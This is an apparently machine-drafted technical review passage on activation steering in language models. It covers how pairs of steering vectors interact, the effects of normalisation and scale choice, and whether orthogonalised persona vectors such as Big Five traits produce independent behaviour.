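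Steering usually involves large pushes, for which a formula based on small ones may fail. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) derived an exact version for activation patching, which replaces the output of one part of a model with the output that part produced on a different prompt. The interaction between two changes to the stream equals one change multiplied by the Hessian, averaged over a parallelogram, and then by the other change. For two steering vectors, the corners of the parallelogram are the streams in the four conditions of the factorial experiment. The interaction is zero if f is linear over this region, or if f is curved but is the sum of one part that depends only on the movement along a and another that depends only on the movement along b.

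Models designed to store their variables separately can meet that condition. Vaidvanathan and colleagues tested 129 small transformers compiled from written programs, with each variable stored in its own perpendicular part of the stream. In 99 of them, every interaction was below 0.00001. In the others, some operation used two changed quantities at once, for instance to compare two counts. Trained models behave differently. GPT-2 small uses 26 of its 144 attention heads to complete sentences such as "John gave a drink to" with the right name. Replacing the outputs of those 26 heads reduced the model's preference for the right name more than replacing the outputs of all 144. Some of the heads are backups that take over when others are disabled, so the effect of disabling one head depends on the state of the rest.

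Because the interaction also scales with the product αβ, doubling both coefficients quadruples it, while each single effect only roughly doubles as long as the response is still linear. Weak steering therefore tends to look additive. *First-Order Steering* (2026) relies on this when it adds vectors for several behaviours, and it gives a small Hessian as the condition for the sum to be accurate. Commonly used strengths may be well outside the range where effects add, as they were for the function vectors in the previous section.

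Curvature also differs greatly between directions. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) studied 36 combinations of model, behaviour and layer, using three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each combination, they estimated the Hessian of the negative log-probability of one target word at the start of the answer, such as "I" for a refusal. The largest curvature was between 50 and 3,727 times the smallest. For sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B, the ratio was 372 at layer 14 and 3,727 at layer 16.

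A difference-in-means vector typically had 1–5% of its squared length in the 15 most curved directions. A random vector would have about 0.4% there, because there are roughly 4,000 directions in total. A random control of matched length may therefore meet less curvature than a trait vector, which is another reason to include vectors for unrelated traits as controls. Azizi and colleagues steered with one vector at a time, so they did not measure the mixed term for any pair of traits.

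Li, Li and Huang (2026) describe the same problem geometrically in *Steering Vector Fields for Context-Aware Inference-Time Control in Large Language Models*. One vector moves the stream to a region where the other vector no longer points in the most effective direction. To test whether the best direction depends on the current state, they replaced the fixed vector in Llama-2-7B with a push towards the average of the 64 nearest activations from examples of the target behaviour. For two of three behaviours, this improved accuracy more than a fixed vector that moved the stream equally far. For the third, narcissism, neither method worked. The result supports the premise, but the states in this test differed because the questions differed, and no second vector was involved.

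### Where the curvature comes from

A transformer's response to added vectors is nonlinear in at least three places. One is normalisation, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size before each attention and MLP step. Suppose the original stream has length 10, and two vectors of length 10 are perpendicular to it and to each other. With vector A alone, the stream has length 14.1, and A's share after normalisation is 10/14.1 = 0.71. With both vectors, the stream has length 17.3, and A's share falls to 0.58. Vector B therefore reduces A's share by 0.13 even though it has no component along A, and it would do the same with its sign reversed. Doubling the dose of A alone gives a share of 0.89, rather than the 1.41 expected if the effect also doubled. This shortfall is much larger than 0.13, so the double-dose control can detect the effect of normalisation.

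When the coefficients are very large, normalisation removes the influence of everything except the vectors. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) proved in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* that as the coefficient grows without limit, the model's scores for the next word come to depend only on the direction of the steering vector and not on the prompt. At a coefficient of 200, the most likely next words under a sycophancy vector included "brilliant" and "impeccable". The proof also applies to a sum of two vectors whose coefficients grow in proportion. In that limit, doubling both coefficients no longer changes the scores, so the effects of the two vectors cannot keep adding.

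Normalisation can also limit a vector's effect at ordinary strengths. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained vectors to improve mathematical reasoning in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found that a vector added after layer 24 worked less well than those added after neighbouring layers. The paper traced the loss to the normalisation step at the start of layer 25, because inserting a vector just after that step largely closed the gap.

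Attention multiplies quantities that both vectors can change. Each token position produces a query, which represents what it is looking for, and a key, which other positions compare with their queries. The match between two positions is the product of one's query and the other's key. If vector A changes the query by δq and vector B changes the key by δk, the new match is

(q + δq)·(k + δk) = q·k + δq·k + q·δk + δq·δk

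The last term exists only when both vectors are present. It can make the model attend to an earlier part of the conversation that it would ignore under either vector alone.

The activation functions inside an MLP often work like thresholds. For example, a unit might output zero for any negative input and pass positive inputs through unchanged. If its normal input is −1.5 and each vector adds 1, the output is zero with either vector alone and 0.5 with both. If its normal input is 0.5, the input stays above the threshold throughout, and the two effects add exactly. So the same two vectors may interact on one prompt but not on another.

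If the experimenter adds the vectors at different layers, even the starting formula for their sum no longer applies. If vector A is added at layer 12 and vector B at layer 20, B combines with the original push from A plus everything that layers 13 to 20 did in response to it. The cosine between the two original vectors doesn't measure their overlap at that point. The order matters too, because B can affect how the earlier layers process A only through the words the model has already written. Li and colleagues warn that vectors extracted separately for several layers may duplicate or oppose each other. Still, the two sycophancy interventions in the previous section, at layers 15 and 20, combined with almost no interaction.

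### How effects build up while the model writes

A model writes one token at a time, predicting each from the text so far, including what it has already written. If a flattery vector makes the model open with "What a brilliant question", that compliment would encourage more praise even if the experimenter then switched the vector off. A score for the whole answer therefore combines the vectors' direct effect on every token with their indirect effect through the earlier text.

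The indirect effect can make two small pushes produce a large change in behaviour. Bigelow and colleagues combined steering with example answers in the prompt, and found that the persona's behaviour appeared rather suddenly once the total push passed a boundary. Their mathematical model predicted how many examples were needed to reach the boundary at each steering strength, with a correlation of 0.97 between predicted and observed values. If a model's own opening sentences act like such examples, two vectors that each fall just short of the boundary could cross it together and keep the rest of the answer past it. This would appear as a large positive interaction even if the vectors added exactly in log odds at the first token.

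Azizi and colleagues found some evidence that small differences accumulate this way. They removed the most curved part of each vector, which changed its length by less than 3% and barely altered the probabilities of the first token. Yet the resulting vectors did better in longer, open-ended text in all 25 conditions tested.

Li and colleagues note that steering often weakens over a long answer, and they attribute this to the residual stream drifting away from the region where the vector was effective. If two vectors fade at different rates, their measured interaction will depend on how much text the judge reads. Experiments can therefore be compared fairly only if their answers are of similar length, and a score for the first token alone may miss most of the interaction.

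### Behaviours that compete for the same answer

The probabilities of all possible next tokens must sum to 1, so a vector that makes some words more likely makes others less likely. Taimeskhanov and colleagues analysed this in a simplified model without normalisation or attention, where each token's raw score changes linearly with steering strength. As strength increased, most tokens still became more probable at first, then declined as a few others gained most of the probability. Tokens unrelated to the target concept peaked at lower strengths than related tokens. In such a model, two traits that use different vocabulary reduce each other's probability at high strengths, even if they are otherwise unrelated.

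Whole answers compete more sharply, because the model must answer a question to agree with the user. In the previous section's invented example, the two vectors together also produced extra refusals, but sycophancy and refusal would compete even without them. Suppose a refusal vector makes the model decline 25% of questions, and a sycophancy vector raises agreement from 20% to 60% among the questions the model answers. Suppose also that each of these effects is the same whether or not the other vector is present. The overall agreement rates are then 20% with neither vector, 60% with sycophancy, 15% with refusal and 45% with both. Adding the separate effects predicts 55%, so the interaction is −10 points. The effects don't add because the overall agreement rate is the share of questions answered multiplied by the agreement rate among those answers.

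Dropping the refusals solves the problem in this example because the quarter of questions the model declines is representative of the whole set. In practice, a refusal vector is likely to affect sensitive questions most. For example, it might make the model decline every sensitive question in a set that is half everyday questions and half sensitive ones.

| Vectors applied | Agreement, everyday questions | Agreement, sensitive questions | Agreement among all answered questions |
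|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| Sycophancy | 30% | 90% | 60% |
| Refusal | 10% | no answers | 10% |
| Both | 30% | no answers | 30% |
| Interaction | 0 | cannot be calculated | −20 points |

On every question that the model still answers, the sycophancy vector has the same effect with and without the refusal vector. The −20 points arise because the last column compares different sets of questions. If one of the vectors changes how often the model refuses, this selection effect affects any analysis that treats refusals as missing data.

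A fairer comparison uses only the questions that the model answers in all four conditions, which here gives an interaction of zero. But this result applies only to everyday questions. The model answers no sensitive questions in the combined condition, so the experiment cannot show how sycophancy and refusal would have combined on them. The comparison also needs several attempts at each question, since a model may decline a question once and answer it another time. Readers can see how much of an interaction comes from competition if a paper reports the refusal rate in each condition and the agreement rates over all questions and over the shared ones.

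### Floors, ceilings and the choice of scale

Even if two vectors add exactly inside the model, their effects on the scores may not add up. Suppose each vector adds 2 to the log odds of a behaviour, so that together they add 4. In percentage points, the difference between their combined effect and the sum of their separate effects depends on the baseline rate of the behaviour.

| Baseline | One vector | Both vectors | Additive prediction | Interaction |
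|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 36% | 13% | +23 points |
| 10% | 45% | 86% | 80% | +6 points |
| 50% | 88% | 98% | 126% | −28 points |

A baseline of about 12% would give an interaction of zero. Near the floor, each vector alone produces almost no visible change, so the combination looks like synergy. Near the ceiling, there is no room for a further increase, so the combination looks like interference. The prediction of 126% is an obvious problem, but a prediction of 95% would be almost as doubtful.

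Averaging over prompts can hide these interactions. If half the prompts have a baseline of 1% and the other half 50%, the average interaction is about −3 points. A reader would conclude that the effects add, although the rates are not additive for any of the prompts. Grouping the prompts by their baseline before calculating the interaction avoids the problem.

Psychologists met the same difficulty in experiments on memory. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, argued that the probability of a correct response matters only as a sign of something underlying it, such as memory strength. Whether two factors interact in their effect on memory strength then depends on how strength translates into probability. If researchers know only that more strength means a higher probability, they can stretch or compress any part of the scale as long as the scores stay in the same order. Interactions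 that can be eliminated by rescaling in this way are called removable.

In a two-by-two experiment, an order-preserving rescaling of the score can remove an interaction if each vector changes the score in the same direction with and without the other. No such rescaling can remove it if either vector raises the score in one case and lowers it in the other, or has an effect in only one case. Equivalently, the interaction is removable exactly when half its size is smaller than the size of either main effect. Garcia Marques et al. (2014), who extended Loftus's argument, call removable interactions uninterpretable.

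By this test, the interaction of −25 points in the previous section's invented example is removable. The sycophancy vector raised the agreement rate whether or not the refusal vector was applied, and the refusal vector lowered it whether or not the sycophancy vector was applied. The effects therefore add on some scale, though not on the log-odds scale, where an interaction of −0.9 remains. If the combined rate had been 10% instead of 30%, the interaction would not be removable, because adding the sycophancy vector to the refusal vector would have lowered agreement from 15% to 10%, and no rescaling can change a decrease into an increase.

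Turner's combinations of a sycophancy vector with fine-tuning show how much the choice of scale matters with real data. The 6-point excess that he called superadditive is a negligible 0.04 in log odds. The 6-point shortfall for the model fine-tuned against sycophancy becomes an excess of 0.5 in log odds, though one of the rates behind that figure is only 2%, so a few answers could change it considerably. A researcher who chose the scale after seeing the results could still have reported a positive, negative or negligible interaction, so it is safer to choose the scale in advance and report the results on a second one too.

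A judge's ratings from 0 to 100 have the same limits. In the humour example from the first section, the unsteered model already scored 87.9, so no combination of vectors could have added more than about 12 points. An average rating also hides how the individual ratings are spread. If a judge rates nearly every answer close to 0 or close to 100, an average of 60 means that roughly 60% of the answers were rated high, and the effects of floors and ceilings in the table apply almost unchanged. Taimeskhanov and colleagues asked a judge only whether a concept was present and measured how often it was. In tests on models from a small GPT to modern systems, this frequency mostly followed an S-shaped curve, flat at both ends, as steering became stronger. The exceptions included cases where the most likely next token was a punctuation mark and the text broke down.

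Breakdown of that kind can create an interaction that passes Loftus's test. If the combined push moves the text past the point where the trait score peaks, vector A may raise the score on its own but lower it when B is present. Rescaling cannot remove this reversal because the score really does fall, but incoherent text causes the fall. A non-removable interaction is therefore evidence about traits only if the coherence ratings stay high in all four conditions. The safe range of coefficients also differs between traits. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), most persona traits scored lower as the coefficient rose from 1 to 20, while a minority, mainly traits of format and style, scored higher. Equal coefficients may therefore put one vector past its peak while the other is still below its own.

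### What pharmacologists count as no interaction

Researchers who test mixtures of drugs or poisons have the same problem, and most of them do not simply add the effects. *What is synergy?*, a review of the subject, names two main reference models for predicting the effect of a mixture whose parts do not interact.

Bliss independence treats each drug as a separate chance to produce the response. If one drug produces it in a share y₁ of cases and another in a share y₂, *What is synergy?* gives the expected share for both as

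y₁ + y₂ − y₁y₂

The subtraction avoids counting the cases in which both drugs would have worked.

Loewe additivity treats the drugs as interchangeable. If a dose of one has the same effect as half that dose of the other, either can replace the other in that ratio. For steering coefficients α and β, it predicts the score y at which

α/α(y) + β/β(y) = 1

where α(y) is the coefficient at which vector A reaches y by itself, and β(y) is the same for B.

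Suppose a model agrees with false claims 20% of the time. Vector A raises this to 40% at coefficient 0.5 and 60% at coefficient 1, but its effect then levels off, reaching only 65% at coefficient 1.5. Vector B at coefficient 1 raises the rate to 40%, the same as A at coefficient 0.5.

| Rule for no interaction | Predicted agreement under both vectors | Assumption about the vectors |
|---|---|---|
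| Addition in percentage points | 80% | Each changes the rate by a fixed amount |
| Addition in log odds | 80% | Each changes the log odds by a fixed amount |
| Bliss independence | 70% | Each has its own, unrelated chance of turning a disagreeing answer into an agreeing one |
| Loewe additivity | 65% | B works as a weaker dose of A |

An observed rate of 70% would count as an interaction of −10 points, zero or +5 points, depending on the rule. More importantly, finding no interaction suggests two separate mechanisms under Bliss, but under Loewe it counts against separate traits, because a single shared dimension would produce the same result.

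Those who favour Loewe cite the sham experiment from pharmacology, in which a drug is combined with itself as if it were two different drugs. A drug can't interact with itself, so a sound reference model should find no interaction. The double-dose control follows the same logic. Bliss fails this test when the dose response is steep. If two copies of one vector each add 2 to the log odds from a baseline of 10%, they produce 86% together, while Bliss predicts 67%, so the vector would seem to have strong synergy with itself. *A critical evaluation of methods to interpret drug combinations* found that simulated mixtures that obeyed Loewe additivity looked synergistic under Bliss when the response curves were steep and antagonistic when they were shallow.

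Passing the sham test doesn't make Loewe the right rule for every pair. *The many dimensions of combination therapy*, a review of antibiotic treatment, concludes that the two models complement each other because they make different assumptions about how drugs act. If two traits are separate, there is no reason to expect their vectors to be interchangeable, so Loewe's success on the sham test is no reason to use it for them.

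Comparing the data with several additivity rules is often more informative than with just one. Anceschi, Huayta and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Additivity of Lead and Benzo[a]pyrene-Induced Neurotoxicity in Caenorhabditis elegans Assays*, exposed nematode worms to the two pollutants and scored the damage to 7,558 neurons. The combined damage clearly exceeded the predictions of an extended Loewe model, but the evidence against the Bliss model was only moderate. The excess was concentrated where a high dose of lead was combined with a moderate dose of benzo[a]pyrene. An experiment with one dose of each could easily have missed it, which is a good argument for testing steering vectors over a grid of strengths too.

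If vector B alone has no effect on trait A's score, all four rules predict that trait A will score the same under both vectors as under vector A alone. A departure from that prediction also passes Loftus's test, because B changes the score when vector A is also applied but not when B is applied alone. This is the most useful comparison for two supposedly separate traits, since its result doesn't depend on a choice of scale.

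This depends on B having no effect on the trait at all, and an effect is hard to detect when the trait is already rare. Suppose a trait appears in 1% of answers, and vector B lowers its log odds by 1. The rate falls to 0.4%, a change too small for most experiments to detect. Vector A raises the rate to 50%, and both vectors together give 27%. B then seems to have no effect by itself but to interact with A by about −23 percentage points. In log odds, B's effect is −1 with or without A, so the interaction is zero. To detect B's effect, the experimenter has to measure it where the trait is already fairly common, for instance on prompts that bring it out without steering.

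## Whether perpendicular vectors give independent behaviour

Experiments provide little evidence that perpendicular steering vectors each change only their own trait. Researchers often measure the angle between two vectors before applying them, and some make the vectors perpendicular to try to keep their effects separate. But in two models, perpendicular personality vectors changed other traits about as much as their own. In a third model, a vector that overlapped heavily with another had only a modest effect on the other's trait.

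### Making two vectors perpendicular

The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a| |b|)

The vectors a = (1, 0) and b = (0.6, 0.8) both have length 1. Their dot product is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6, so the cosine of the angle between them is 0.6 and the angle is about 53°.

Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation keeps the first vector and removes from the second the part that points along the first. If a comes first, the calculation is

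b − 0.6a = (0.6, 0.8) − (0.6, 0) = (0, 0.8)

which becomes (0, 1) after rescaling to length 1. If b comes first, it is

a − 0.6b = (1, 0) − (0.36, 0.48) = (0.64, −0.48)

which becomes (0.8, −0.6). The order therefore determines which vector changes. With more than two vectors, each loses its overlap with all the earlier ones.

Löwdin orthogonalisation doesn't depend on the order. In this example it turns both vectors by 18°, in opposite directions.

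Suppose the first number controls only trait A and the second controls only trait B. Vector a then changes only trait A. Vector b, which is meant for trait B, also changes trait A, perhaps because the examples of trait B showed some of trait A too.

| Method | Vector for A | Vector for B | Cross-effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | B's vector raises A |
| Gram–Schmidt, a first | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | None |
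| Gram–Schmidt, b first | (0.8, −0.6) | (0.6, 0.8) | A's vector lowers B, and B's raises A |
| Löwdin | (0.95, −0.32) | (0.32, 0.95) | The same two, but smaller |

All three methods produce a cosine of 0, but only one separates the traits. Starting with b creates a cross-effect that the original vectors didn't have. The angles alone can't show which order is right.

For small pushes, the cross-effect of vector A on trait B is α·gᵀa, where g lists the slopes of trait B's score, as in the previous section. Orthogonalisation sets bᵀa to zero. This also makes gᵀa zero if g points along b, but computing b as a difference in means doesn't guarantee that it does. Interactions depend on curvature, which the angle between the vectors doesn't determine either. Perpendicular directions can also affect each other in later layers. For example, *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025)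 reports that removing one of two perpendicular refusal directions from a model's activations changed how strongly the activations pointed along the other.

### Big Five vectors in two models

Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) ran the fullest test of orthogonalisation in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, with LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-8B. They tested the Big Five, the dimensions psychologists most often use to describe personality: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

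Their vectors follow the method in *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (Bhandari, Fay and colleagues, 2025). For each trait, the method calculates a difference in means at every candidate layer and takes a weighted average of the results. It then steers at two layers, one fixed for the trait and one chosen for each prompt. Because the vectors are averages, the angles between them may differ from the angles between the traits' directions at any single layer.

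The experiment compared six treatments of the vectors. The table shows how much overlap remained in LLaMA and how much signal each vector retained, which appears to be measured by the cosine between the vector before and after treatment.

| Treatment | Largest remaining cosine, ignoring sign | Signal retention |
|---|---|---|
| None | above 0.5 | 1 |
| Soft whitening, meant to reduce all overlaps | below 0.00000001 | 0.83 to 0.94 |
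| Gram–Schmidt | below 0.00000001 | −1.00 to 0.63 |
| Full removal of overlaps above 0.5 | 0.466 | 0.63 to 1.00 |
| Half removal of overlaps above 0.5 | 0.527 | 0.85 to 1.00 |
| Löwdin ("hard orthonormalisation") | below 0.00000001 | 0.83 to 0.94 |

The soft whitening evidently removed all the overlap, so it was practically the same treatment as Löwdin, and the two gave nearly identical behavioural results.

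Bhandari and colleagues steered with one vector at a time, so their experiment measures cross-effects but not interactions. They used each vector once with a positive coefficient and once with a negative one, and GPT-4o-mini rated the answers on all five traits from 1 to 5. The effect is the rating under positive steering minus the rating under negative steering, so it can't exceed 4 points. Each cell in the table below gives the result for the original vectors and then for the Löwdin vectors, and the letters show which other trait changed most.

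| Vector | LLaMA, own trait | LLaMA, largest cross-effect | Mistral, own trait | Mistral, largest cross-effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness (O) | 3.1 → 2.9 | −3.5 (N) → −3.0 (N) | 3.3 → 3.1 | 3.3 (A) → 2.8 (A) |
| Conscientiousness (C) | 2.9 → 2.9 | −2.9 (N) → 2.6 (A) | 2.2 → 2.4 | −2.0 (N) → 2.0 (A) |
| Extraversion (E) | 3.0 → 3.0 | −3.1 (N) → −2.5 (N) | 3.1 → 3.3 | 3.3 (A) → 3.0 (A) |
| Agreeableness (A) | 3.3 → 3.7 | 2.8 (C) → −3.1 (N) | 2.7 → 2.8 | −3.3 (N) → −2.3 (N) |
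| Neuroticism (N) | 3.1 → 3.2 | −3.1 (A) → −3.1 (A) | 0.7 → 0.1 | −1.2 (E) → −1.1 (E) |

Making the vectors perpendicular reduced the average size of the largest cross-effects from 3.1 to 2.9 points in LLaMA and from 2.6 to 2.2 in Mistral. The perpendicular vectors still changed some other trait about as much as the one they targeted. For example, in LLaMA the perpendicular openness vector raised openness by 2.9 points, extraversion by 3.0, agreeableness by 2.7 and conscientiousness by 1.9, and lowered neuroticism by 3.0.

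Bhandari and colleagues suggest that such changes are movements along a broad social axis in the model. The judge could also explain part of the pattern, since it might rate a lively, friendly answer highly on several traits at once. This tendency can't explain all of it, because the conscientiousness vector lowered extraversion by 1.1 points in LLaMA while raising agreeableness by 2.6.

The numbers are also imprecise, because each seems to be an average over only 8 to 10 questions. They are all multiples of a tenth, a ninth or an eighth of a point, depending on the vector, which matches the 10, 9 or 8 questions that the standard 44-item inventory has for the corresponding trait. Differences of a few tenths between treatments may be noise, but cross-effects of 3 points on a 4-point range are too large to be noise.

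According to the abstract, orthogonalisation can reduce steering strength, but the ratings show almost no loss. The average effect on a vector's own trait stayed at 3.1 points in LLaMA and fell from 2.4 to 2.3 in Mistral. The main drawback the paper reports is lower fluency, also rated from 1 to 5. When LLaMA was steered towards extraversion, fluency fell from 4.9 to 3.8. The 4.9 figure comes from the earlier paper, though, so other differences between the two experiments may explain part of the fall.

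Gram–Schmidt appeared to disrupt steering the most. In LLaMA, the conscientiousness vector now lowered conscientiousness by 3.0 points, and the extraversion vector lowered extraversion by 3.1. Bhandari and colleagues attribute these reversals to the order of the vectors, but a more likely cause is the QR decomposition, the standard routine they used for the calculation, which may return a vector with its sign flipped. Gram–Schmidt itself can't reverse a vector, because what remains after the subtraction always points less than 90° away from the original. The two effects are also almost exactly the original ones with the opposite sign, as a sign flip would produce.

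### The model or the questionnaire

*Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, also found that removing the overlap between trait vectors with Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation produced negligible behavioural change. It compared the Big Five, the Myers–Briggs types (MBTI) and an ad hoc list of traits across three families of models. The first two sets gave nearly perpendicular vectors even before orthogonalisation, with an effective rank of 97–99%, against 85% for the ad hoc list.

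Effective rank summarises how many distinct directions a set of vectors covers. A common way to calculate it starts with the singular values of the matrix that has the vectors as its rows. These measure how far the set extends in each of several perpendicular directions. Dividing each by their sum gives shares pᵢ, and then

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

For two vectors of length 1 with cosine similarity c, the singular values are √(1 + c) and √(1 − c). At c = 0.6 they are 1.26 and 0.63, so their shares of the total are 2/3 and 1/3 and the effective rank is 1.89, or 94% of the maximum of 2. Some researchers square the singular values first, which gives 82% for the same two vectors. Others count the singular values above a threshold, which would usually give 100%. Percentages from different studies are comparable only if the studies define effective rank the same way.

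The effective rank can also be high even when two vectors overlap a lot. If two of five vectors have a cosine of 0.6 and all other pairs are perpendicular, the formula gives 98%, so a result of 97–99% doesn't show that every pair is close to perpendicular.

The workshop study concludes that independence comes primarily from how the framework was designed. A plausible reason is that the angles between the vectors largely reflect the wording of the trait definitions. Psychologists developed the Big Five partly by grouping descriptions that tend to go together in people, so that the dimensions would overlap as little as possible. Prompts based on those definitions therefore describe clearly different behaviour. An ad hoc list may contain traits with similar definitions, such as warmth and kindness, and the prompts for them would produce similar text.

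Near-perpendicular vectors are also weak evidence that traits are separate because vectors made mostly of noise would look independent too. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random vectors typically has a magnitude of about 0.016. A large overlap is less likely to occur by chance, though it may come from the examples used to make the vectors rather than from the model.

Other researchers found substantial overlap between vectors based on the same framework, so its design can't be the whole explanation. At least one pair of Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim's Big Five vectors had a cosine above 0.5 in LLaMA. In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) extracted a separate vector for each end of the five dimensions in Qwen2.5-7B. They call these vectors approximately orthogonal, but the vectors for calm and dependable, which belong to different dimensions, had a cosine of 0.751. *Personas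 Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* found that the vector for a single trait, such as assertiveness, also changes with the persona the model has adopted when the vector is extracted.

The negligible effect of Gram–Schmidt is also less surprising for the two established frameworks. If two vectors have a cosine of 0.1, Gram–Schmidt turns one of them by only 6°, so behaviour should hardly change. The ad hoc list was the harder test because its vectors overlapped more.

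### Overlapping vectors with a small cross-effect

Feng and colleagues tested how a large overlap between two vectors affects steering. The vectors for nervous and careless had a cosine similarity of 0.601. The researchers steered with the nervous vector alone and had a judge rate both traits from 0 to 100.

| Coefficient of the nervous vector | Nervous score | Careless score |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 6.6 | 1.9 |
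| 0 | 13.0 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 45.6 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 96.8 | 18.2 |

At a coefficient of 2, the nervousness vector raised nervousness by 83.8 points and carelessness by 15.4, or 18% as much. If the two vectors are about equally long, this moved the residual stream as far in the careless direction as the careless vector does at a coefficient of 1.2. The careless vector raised carelessness by 81 points at a coefficient of 1. Based on the overlap alone, carelessness would therefore have risen several times more than it did.

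Part of the contrast between the two traits comes from the scale, because carelessness started near zero. Treating the ratings as percentages and converting them to log odds makes the effect on carelessness 38% of the effect on nervousness, which is still modest for such similar vectors. Apparently, either the part of the nervous vector that lies along the careless vector adds little to the judge's carelessness ratings, or the rest of the nervous vector counteracts it.

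### Perpendicular vectors with the same effect

Nearly perpendicular vectors can also change the same trait. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026) compares a sycophancy vector with vectors for roles such as skeptic and judge. A role vector is the difference between a model's average activations when it plays the role and when it acts as its usual assistant. Kelkar and colleagues extracted the role vectors without examples labelled for sycophancy, but used such examples to choose the steering coefficients.

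The test used Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B, with 300 philosophical questions in which the user states an opinion and the model chooses between two answers. Sycophancy was measured as the log-probability of the answer that matches the user's opinion minus that of the other answer. A decrease in this difference means less sycophancy.

| Vector | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, subtracted | −0.88 | −1.97 |
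| Skeptic | −0.71 | −1.82 |
| Devil's advocate | −0.52 | −2.27 |
| Judge | −0.56 | −1.70 |
| Random vectors, average | −0.15 | −0.76 |

On average, the three role vectors reduced sycophancy 68% as much as the sycophancy vector did in Gemma and 98% as much in Qwen. Yet none of them had a cosine with the sycophancy vector above 0.17 in absolute value. In Gemma, the cosines were zero or slightly positive, so any overlap pushed slightly towards sycophancy and doesn't explain why each role vector reduced it.

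The Gemma result is also more reliable. In Qwen, random vectors of the same length reduced sycophancy too, and their effects varied widely (standard deviation 0.91). Some of the apparent agreement there between the role vectors and the sycophancy vector may therefore be a general response to adding any vector of that length. Kelkar and colleagues caution that a small cosine doesn't show that the vectors work through different mechanisms. The vectors may point in different directions but affect the same later process.

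### The choice of dot product

The angle between two vectors also depends on the coordinates the model uses. Suppose one layer produces the perpendicular vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1). If that layer instead doubled the first number and the next layer halved it before using it, the model's output would stay the same, but the vectors would become (2, 1) and (2, −1), with a cosine of (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) prove in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that a simple network layer allows any invertible change of coordinates of this kind. A real transformer allows fewer changes, because normalisation divides the residual stream by its ordinary length, which stretching one coordinate would alter. Ordinary angles therefore have some meaning in a transformer, but training may still make activations vary far more along some directions than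 others for reasons unrelated to the traits.

Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch proposed the causal inner product in 2023 to deal with this problem. Its purpose is to make two concepts perpendicular if either can change without the other, such as the language of a text and the gender of a person in it. It uses the unembedding vectors, which the model uses to turn its final activation into a score for each possible next token. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) describes it as an ordinary dot product taken after a rescaling, which is equivalent to

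⟨x, y⟩ = xᵀΣ⁻¹y

Here Σ is the covariance of the unembedding vectors, a table of how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. The formula gives less weight to directions in which the vectors vary a lot. If the first number has variance 4 and the second has variance 1, the product of (2, 1) and (2, −1) is 4/4 − 1 = 0, so the vectors are perpendicular again.

Some evidence suggests that this correction matters. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) extracted features from unembedding vectors with and without the rescaling, and the features found without it had no coherent meaning. However, *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) notes that unrelated concepts are often nearly perpendicular in LLaMA-2 even under the ordinary dot product, although the training objective doesn't require this.

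As *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) points out, the causal inner product describes the fixed vectors for output tokens, while steering changes activations that depend on the input. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the transformation that connects the two kinds of vector. This transformation implies that final-layer activations need the opposite correction, with Σ in place of Σ⁻¹, so using the same formula for both could make the distortion worse. Neither formula has a clear justification for a vector added halfway through the model.

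### Different vectors for the same behaviour

Venkatesh and Kurapath's main argument is that behaviour doesn't determine a steering vector. For small pushes, the change in the model's output scores is αJv, where J is the Jacobian, a table of how much each output score changes with each number in the stream. If J turns some vector v₀ into zero, then

J(v + v₀) = Jv

and v and v + v₀ have the same effect. The directions that J turns into zero form its null space.

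Two pairs of vectors can have the same effects on behaviour but different angles between them. Suppose the residual stream has three numbers and the output ignores the third. The vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) change different things and are perpendicular. The vectors (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) have the same effects as the first pair, but their cosine is 0.5. With (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, −1), it is −0.5. An experimenter who sees only the behaviour can't tell which pair is correct, so the angle between two estimated vectors is not the angle between the traits themselves.

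In a real model, the null space may contain only the zero vector, because there are many more output tokens than dimensions in the residual stream. The argument then depends on directions that barely affect the output, and these may differ between prompts.

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested their prediction on five traits, including formality and truthfulness, in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. They added a random perpendicular vector to each trait vector and compared the trait scores using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. The average d was 0.12 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, and values below 0.2 are conventionally considered negligible. In a second test, they extracted each trait's vector by two methods. The cosines between the two versions ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet d stayed below 0.27.

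These results support a weaker claim than the theory makes. In the first test, the random vectors had length 1 while the trait vectors kept their original length, so the random part may have been relatively small. In a further test with random vectors as long as the trait vectors, adding a random vector changed the output scores 54% to 105% as much as adding the trait vector did. A vector in the null space would not have changed them at all. But the changes caused by the random vectors may have little to do with the trait.

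Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that adding the perpendicular vector changed the output less than replacing the trait vector with a random one. In Qwen, the first change was 0.67 to 0.73 times the size of the second. Distance alone would predict a ratio of about 0.71, because replacing a vector with a perpendicular one of equal length moves the stream √2 times as far as adding the perpendicular one. In Llama, the ratio was 0.47 to 0.68, which distance doesn't fully explain.

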